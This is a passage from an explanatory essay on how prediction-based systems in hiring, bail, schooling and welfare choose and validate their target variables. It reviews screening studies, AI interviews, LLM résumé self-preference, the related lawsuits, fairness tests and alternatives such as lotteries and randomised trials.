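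Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Their results should have been better if managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, so the researchers conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken. But nobody assigned exceptions at random, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants turned down offers would look like one who had ignored them. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location and adjusting for their applicants.

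Managers might also have made exceptions to hire people who worked faster, even if they would leave sooner. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that exceptions raised it. Output per hour was also about the same for workers with green, yellow and red ratings. This comparison covers only people who were hired, and managers may have chosen low scorers who had other strengths. Still, it gives employers no reason to expect workers with green ratings to be faster. The test helped firms that were losing money on turnover, but it might do little for a firm whose staff stay for years and work slowly.

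### Screening that explores unfamiliar applicants

Li and colleagues tested a different kind of improvement at the company described earlier, the one with the interviews and the vote. It received about 200 applications per opening, and recruiters rejected 95% of them from the résumé alone. About one in ten of the applicants they interviewed was hired. The researchers had 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019. They trained models on the earlier ones and simulated how the models would have chosen interviewees from the later ones.

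One was an ordinary model, which selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other, called an *upper confidence bound* model, adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose graduates of a familiar university have an estimated 30% chance, plus or minus 3 points, and graduates of an unfamiliar college have an estimated 25% chance, plus or minus 15 points. The ordinary model selects someone from the familiar university. The upper confidence bound model compares the tops of the two ranges, 33% and 40%, and selects someone from the unfamiliar college. If several such interviews go badly, the estimate for that college becomes lower and more certain, and the model stops selecting its graduates. Interviewing people from uncertain groups corrects the kind of error that kept the tutoring agency from ever hiring retired engineers again.

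| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, but a much smaller share of those the ordinary model chose and a much larger share of those the exploring model chose. Both models would have saved the company many wasted interviews.

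The hire rates for the models are estimates, because many of the applicants the models selected were never interviewed. The researchers filled the gaps with the results of interviewed applicants who had similar résumés. This works only if recruiters were not using helpful information that is missing from the data. That assumption seems reasonable here, since recruiters had largely the same information and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants who passed a strict recruiter did no better at interview than those who passed a lenient one. If recruiters could spot good applicants in ways the data did not capture, those who passed the strict recruiters should have done better.

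Success in this study means being hired, which requires both an offer and the applicant's acceptance. The models therefore predict the judgement of the company's interviewers. Predicting their judgement is better than imitating the recruiters who read the résumés, because interviewers know much more about the applicant, but the models also learn any prejudice the interviewers have. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of people. In that group, their models' scores correlated more positively with later performance than those of a model that imitated the recruiters. The researchers describe this evidence as noisy, and it can't establish whether the people the models chose would have done better work.

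### Interviews conducted by AI

Software can now conduct job interviews as well as score them. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

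AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work. The share of all applicants who started and were still there after 30 days rose by 17%, so starters were about as likely to stay a month as before. The employer had therefore found more acceptable people among the same applicants, with no visible drop in 30-day retention. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI.

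Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence about cause and effect than the other two studies. But two of its three outcomes are steps in the hiring process, and a month is a short time to judge anyone's work. The experiment also supports a narrower use of AI than many vendors offer, because the software gathered information and people evaluated it.

### Applications written by AI

All these tools depend on what applicants submit, which language models have changed. A tailored cover letter used to be informative partly because it took effort. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong ones but only 20% of the weak ones tailor their letters. A tailored letter then raises the chance that its writer is strong from 50% to 80%. Once a chatbot can tailor a letter in seconds, every applicant sends a tailored one, and the chance goes back to 50%. In strategic classification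 terms, changing this feature now takes almost no effort.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found this pattern on Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before language models were widely available, but not afterwards. Using a simulation of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These estimates are for short freelance jobs, where employers have little other information about applicants. Employers who interview applicants would presumably be affected less.

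Employers have also begun to use language models to read job applications. A general-purpose model can rank résumés without training on the employer's records, so there may be no label. The stand-in for good work is then whatever the model associates with a good résumé, which is even harder for the employer to examine than a label.

Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves to résumés of similar quality written by people. Any such preference is an error, because an applicant's choice of chatbot has nothing to do with the job. In simulations covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes to the screening more than halved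 the bias. The effect may be larger or smaller today, since the hiring was simulated and companies have since replaced the models tested.

In a company announcement carried by Utah Business (2025), Mike Hudy, chief scientist at HireVue, which sells other kinds of assessment, said that résumés had never predicted job success strongly and that generative AI was making them "even less reliable". His company stands to gain if employers agree, although the research on cover letters points the same way. A recorded interview is harder to delegate than a letter, but candidates can read out answers written by a chatbot, so scores based on transcripts may also become less reliable.

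### What the lawsuits are about

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred unsuccessful applications to employers that used its systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go forward on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

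In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, another company that scores candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argued that its assessments are consumer reports, like credit files, and that people should be able to see and correct them. Like the Houston teachers' surviving claim, this one would help people correct wrong data if it succeeded, but would not help them challenge a poor target.

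Discrimination law bears more closely on what counts as good work, but only indirectly. Under American rules on *disparate impact*, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it screens out one group much more than another. One common warning sign is a selection rate below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If plaintiffs show such a disparity by race or sex, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Employers have to defend the target variable only at this stage. The defence is easier in age cases, where an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

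A vendor can reduce a disparity without improving the target its model predicts. In an example from Leutner and colleagues, women passed an assessment at 0.76 times the rate of men. After HireVue removed language that differed between the sexes or gave it less weight, the ratio rose to 0.93, while the correlation between the assessment and human ratings fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Applicants had good reason to welcome the change, but the model still predicted the same ratings. An employer may do better to change the target. Passi and Barocas point out that a different target might serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people from a disadvantaged group.

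A target can also capture exactly what the employer wants and still leave some people worse off. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its model passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, which would limit their hours. An economist testifies that the model is unbiased because it maximises profits as intended. Kasy objects that this definition of bias protects the employer's interests, and prefers to judge such systems by their effects on people's welfare. Better measurement can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether to judge promotions by profit or by welfare.

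Some newer rules require tests for disparity alone. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent audit, which compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't cover age, the subject of the collective claim against Workday. It also doesn't have to show that the scores predict anything about the job, so a tool that scored applicants at random would normally pass.

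## How targets can be chosen, tested and limited

New York City's audit rule leaves the choice of target to the employer. An institution that wants to go further than the rule has options ranging from changing only the label the model predicts to giving up the model.

### A better label

A good way to replace a faulty label is to measure the outcome itself, at least for a sample of people. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using American health survey data on 18,000 adults. The survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes, and staff also tested everyone's blood. A model trained on diagnoses alone underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, probably because they had less access to doctors. Adding race as an input didn't fix this. The researchers instead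 combined the blood tests and diagnoses into a new label.

This remedy addresses systematic target error, as did the switch from cost to chronic conditions in the health programme. It is expensive, because somebody has to pay for the blood tests, and it only works where something like a blood test exists. The school could test a sample of each tutor's pupils, but if the head and the parents disagree about what tutoring is for, choosing a new label only favours one side.

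An institution can also keep a faulty label and correct for it when making decisions. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020) that an employer who suspects performance reviews are biased against a group should still train a model on them, then set a different hiring threshold for that group. The reviews still help rank people within each group. If clients rate tutors who trained abroad 8 points too low, the school would add 8 points to those tutors' scores.

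That works if the school knows the figure and it is the same for everybody in the group. If clients take 16 points off half of these tutors for their accents and nothing off the rest, adding 8 to each of their scores still leaves them in the wrong order. Discrimination law may also forbid separate thresholds.

### Several measures and their weights

Combining several measures reduces random error and can make gaming harder, but it does not remove errors that the measures share. If parents and managers both underrate tutors who trained abroad, those tutors' average ratings will also be too low.

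A weighted sum also sets an exchange rate between the measures, sometimes by accident. Suppose the school expresses pupils' test gains and clients' ratings in standard deviations and gives them equal weight. This year the standard deviation is 10 points for gains and 0.3 stars for ratings, so one star counts for as much as about 33 points of learning. Next year the ratings vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 stars, so one star counts for as much as about 67 points, although nobody at the school decided to double its value.

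The rate at which one measure offsets another is also constant, so a tutor whose pupils learn nothing can make up for it with enough stars. The school can prevent this by setting a minimum for each measure, but somebody then has to choose the minimums.

Better data can't determine how much weight each goal should get, because people want different things. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should share out free rides to court, which keep people from being jailed for missing a hearing. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to keep as many people as possible out of jail would help 730 people, with 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Dividing the rides equally would help 710. The equal split was the most popular option, and 19% of respondents chose to help the most people. Many wanted to give Black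 residents more than half of the rides.

People may not know which weights they want until they see the results. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. The school's governors would therefore do better to compare the lists of tutors that different weights produce than to debate in the abstract whether a weight should be 50% or 70%.

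Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion about a system holds on each of several proxies. This can make it unnecessary to choose weights for them. If a new way of choosing tutors improves test scores, attendance and pupils' confidence, it is better whatever positive weights those three measures are given.

### Coston's test for a forbidden target

A developer can also look for signs of a bad target before anyone uses the model. Coston's test, mentioned earlier for college admissions, does this by checking discriminant validity. A model has discriminant validity with respect to a forbidden outcome, such as race, if

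average loss on the forbidden outcome > average loss on each permitted outcome

*Loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. One common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If that probability was 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it was 10%, the loss is 2.3.

With several permitted outcomes, the test works as follows.

1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose. The same score might then mean a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
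2. Calculate each person's loss on every outcome, and rank the losses from smallest to largest.
3. Average the forbidden outcome's rank over all the people.
4. Shuffle each person's losses among the outcomes at random, recalculate the average rank, and repeat many times.
5. Pass the model only if the real average rank is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The admissions model that passed the test for sex but failed it for race used American law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three outcomes, sex was the worst-predicted for 46% of people, and race was the best-predicted for 91%. A version trained to keep race out of its predictions also failed the test for race.

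The failures are harder to interpret than they look, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, a score that contains no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average loss of 0.25, and a 50% chance of above-median grades, for an average loss of 0.69. Recalibration puts the predictions on a common scale, but an outcome that most people share is still easier to guess than one that is evenly split, so even a random score would fail the test.

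The AUC does not have this problem, and it supports Coston's concern about the original model. That model's AUC was 0.89 for race but 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. The evidence against the version that hid race is weaker. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, so it may have failed mainly because so few people in the data were not white.

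A model can also fail because the sample is too small, so Coston advises collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the target rather than adjusting the model until it passes. Developers should also decide in advance which models and forbidden outcomes to test, and use a stricter standard when there are several, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a model will pass by luck.

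Passing the test covers only the forbidden outcome that someone thought to specify. When Coston applied the test to COMPAS, the tool narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. A slightly lower p-value would have meant a pass, but it would not have shown whether arrests measure crime.

### A measure that nobody is rewarded for

Tests run before a target is introduced can't show how people will respond to it. To find out, an institution needs a separate measure of the same goal that doesn't affect anyone's pay, job or ranking. If the rewarded measure rises and the separate one doesn't, the improvement is probably not real.

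In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob studied Chicago's schools after the city attached serious consequences to one set of tests. Scores on those tests rose sharply, but the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on a separate, low-stakes state exam. An official who saw only the first set of results would have concluded that these pupils had learned much more.

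The school with twenty tutors could give an unannounced test to two randomly chosen pupils of each tutor. If pupils' gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for all forty pupils is typically off by about 1.6 points, which is accurate enough to show a large change. The average for one tutor's two pupils is typically off by about 7 points. This imprecision is useful because it gives managers little reason to rank tutors by the new test.

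Such a measure costs money and takes up lesson time, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. It is also still a proxy, since a written mathematics test will not show whether pupils still dread the subject, however carefully the school guards it. The measure also stops being independent once people are pressured to make it match the rewarded measure, as Houston's teachers alleged had happened with classroom observations.

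### Trials of decisions

Results on a separate measure may improve for reasons other than the model. To test whether the model caused an improvement, an institution can run a trial that randomly selects which cases staff decide with the model and which they decide without it. The institution then compares the results for everybody, including people who were turned down.

Trials can reveal failures that accuracy figures don't show. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching unemployed people with programmes. The tool recommended the programme it estimated would help each person most, which is a better target than risk alone, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

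People can also use a tool unevenly. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, White defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this was because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the scores alone would not have revealed this difference between judges.

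Comparing results before and after a change is cheaper than a trial but less reliable. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state adopted risk scores in 2017. Liu and colleagues warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, so it is hard to say how much of such a fall the scores caused.

Trials take a long time when the outcome does, and they need many people. Suppose two methods of choosing students for help give different results for only a fifth of students, and the better method raises graduation among that fifth from 80% to 85%. The gain over all students is one percentage point, and a trial would need nearly 25,000 students per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Randomising only the students for whom the methods give different results would reduce this to about 900 per group. That is still too many for a single school, and the Wisconsin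 study shows that a smaller comparison can settle little.

### Welfare as the objective

A trial also requires somebody to say what counts as a better result. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose that developers take people's welfare as the objective from the start. They define it as

welfare = average of w(x) × u(x, y; π)

where π is the policy for allocating something scarce, u is how much a person with features x and outcome y benefits under that policy, and w is the weight that person receives. A "social planner", such as a government, chooses the weights.

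One of their examples is a school that offers extra help with an exam that students must pass to graduate. The school predicts which students the help will be effective for, but doesn't consider how much each would gain from passing. Suppose help would raise Ana's chance of passing by 20 percentage points and Ben's by 15, but a pass is worth twice as much to Ben because he needs it for an apprenticeship. If a pass is worth 1 to Ana, helping her adds 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 to expected welfare, and helping Ben adds 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. A school that maximises the expected number of passes would therefore help Ana, even though helping Ben would add more welfare when both students are weighted equally.

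Rosenfeld and Xu point out that accuracy is itself a welfare function, in which everyone gains 1 from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and everyone has the same weight. A developer who maximises accuracy has therefore taken a position on whose interests matter, probably without noticing.

This makes the value judgements visible, but most of the difficulty is now in measuring u. The school has no record of how much a pass is worth to Ben, and if it asks, students competing for places have a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu list the difficulty of measuring and comparing benefits between people among the criticisms of their approach. They also mention the economist Amartya Sen's alternative, which focuses on what people are able to do and be rather than on how much they value what they get, but somebody would still have to measure those abilities.

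The approach is most useful where a rough measure of benefit can change a decision, as in the experiment with Nigerian borrowers. It helps little when people disagree about what teaching is for, because they would disagree about u as well as w.

### Limiting what the model decides

An institution that can't fix its target can give it less influence, depending on what is at stake. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday in order to advertise to them. They would demand much more of a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, or that belongs to a public body whose decisions people can't avoid.

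Reporting a score in broad bands is one way to reduce its influence. If predictions of tutoring quality are typically off by 10 points, there is little reason to prefer an applicant with 73 to one with 71, and a band from 60 to 80 treats them alike. But small differences still matter at the edges of a band, so an applicant with 59 has the same problem as the Houston teachers just below a cut-off.

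Choosing by lottery within a band gives no weight to small differences. Wang and colleagues suggest *partial lotteries*, which select at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The more accurate the score, the more this lowers the average quality of those selected. Suppose the school draws its twenty tutors at random from the top 150 of its 400 applicants instead of taking the top twenty. If the score has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, the average quality of its hires falls from about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean to 0.7. If the correlation is 0.24, the average that Liff and colleagues found between HireVue's interview scores and job performance, the quality of hires falls only from 0.5 to 0.24.

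When a lottery decides which qualified applicants are hired, one with an inflated score is no more likely to be chosen than the others. A lottery for places on a support programme also serves as a trial of the programme, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries are unsuitable for some decisions, such as setting bail, where similar people have a strong claim to the same treatment.

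Published categories are another alternative. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers instead of scoring everyone's risk of death. People could work out when their turn would come, and the public could argue about whether health workers deserved priority for the risks they had taken. But categories are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

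People can also have a right to challenge a decision, which mainly protects them from wrong data. In the Netherlands, authorities using an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect records that the parents could not correct. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But a right to correct data does not let people challenge the target itself, as the Houston ruling showed. A teacher could do that only if the district also had to consider other evidence of good teaching.

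Appeals also use up some of the time that automation saves. Suppose a model saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, or about 1,670 hours. If 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes two hours, appeals use up 1,000 of those hours.

Sometimes the institution doesn't need a prediction. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates makes them more likely to appear. American officials also considered and rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained. The predictions were not very accurate (AUC 0.68), and younger patients would have had less reason to protect their kidneys, since early failure would have improved their chance of a transplant.

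### Who should have to prove their case

Wang and colleagues think developers should have to justify any system that predicts people's futures to make decisions about them. At present, critics usually have to show that a system does harm. They argue that these systems are accepted on the promise that they will be accurate, fair and efficient, and that a system that breaks this promise has no claim to the power it exercises.

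Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future: predictions that don't lead to good decisions, targets that don't match the real goal, unrepresentative training data, unequal errors across groups, gaming, costly appeals and the basic difficulty of predicting social outcomes. They examined eight important systems, including COMPAS, HireVue and Upstart, and found some evidence of every flaw in each one. Because the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building these systems, they expect new ones to have them too. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer answers these objections, and they offer 27 questions for assessing its legitimacy.

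For 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, Wang and colleagues have only partial or circumstantial evidence, drawn from similar systems or their own analysis. They blame this partly on developers' secrecy, which is a good reason to place the burden on developers, who have data that their critics usually lack. A more serious difficulty is that finding a flaw in a system doesn't show that it is worse than whatever it replaced. Wang and colleagues partly recognise this, accepting that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

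### Comparing models with human judgement

Human decision-makers also rely on proxies, such as a firm handshake or a familiar university, and nobody can inspect how much weight they give each one. They also often predict less accurately than statistical rules do. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with such rules in predicting health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

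*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known comparison from the courts. It simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's. As Narayanan reports, it estimated that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These gains are large, and critics who want judges to keep making the decisions have to explain why the gains are not worth having.

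Models may also make prejudice easier to detect. Rambachan and colleagues show that if regulators can see a firm's data, training process and decision rule, they can in theory eliminate deliberate discrimination, which they can't do when managers decide in private. The proof assumes that people from different groups with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average. Regulators also rarely have such complete access.

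Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that many public decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that hardly any social decision is like this. A high bail amount, for instance, can make a person more likely to reoffend.

They also dispute the main example in the 2015 paper, which proposes giving fewer hip and knee replacements to patients likely to die within a year. Replacing the riskiest tenth of recipients with other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, almost four for each operation avoided. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each group would benefit, which neither the death rate nor this ratio measures.

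The bail study has a similar gap. It compares judges and the model at given rates of jailing and crime, but doesn't settle how many people should be in jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, a court could adopt the better predictor and still be wrong to detain most of the people the predictor selects.

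A fair comparison of people and models would have to judge both by an outcome that neither targets. It would also have to cover people whose outcomes nobody observed. For example, a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so the records don't show whether the judge was right to detain them. The comparison should also test the decisions staff make with the model's help, because we learn little about judges like those in Kentucky from a simulation in which everyone obeys the model.

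A comparison between a model and human judgement should also include a simple formula, short enough to print on a card. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and in which a model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. These results weaken the case for COMPAS, but they don't show that human judgement is better than statistics.

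The school could fill ten of its vacancies using the model and ten using its interviewers, then give all the pupils the same unrewarded test. But if tutors' true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the two groups' averages would typically differ by about 1.8 points by chance alone, even if the test measured those effects perfectly. Schools of this size would have to pool their results to learn which method works better.
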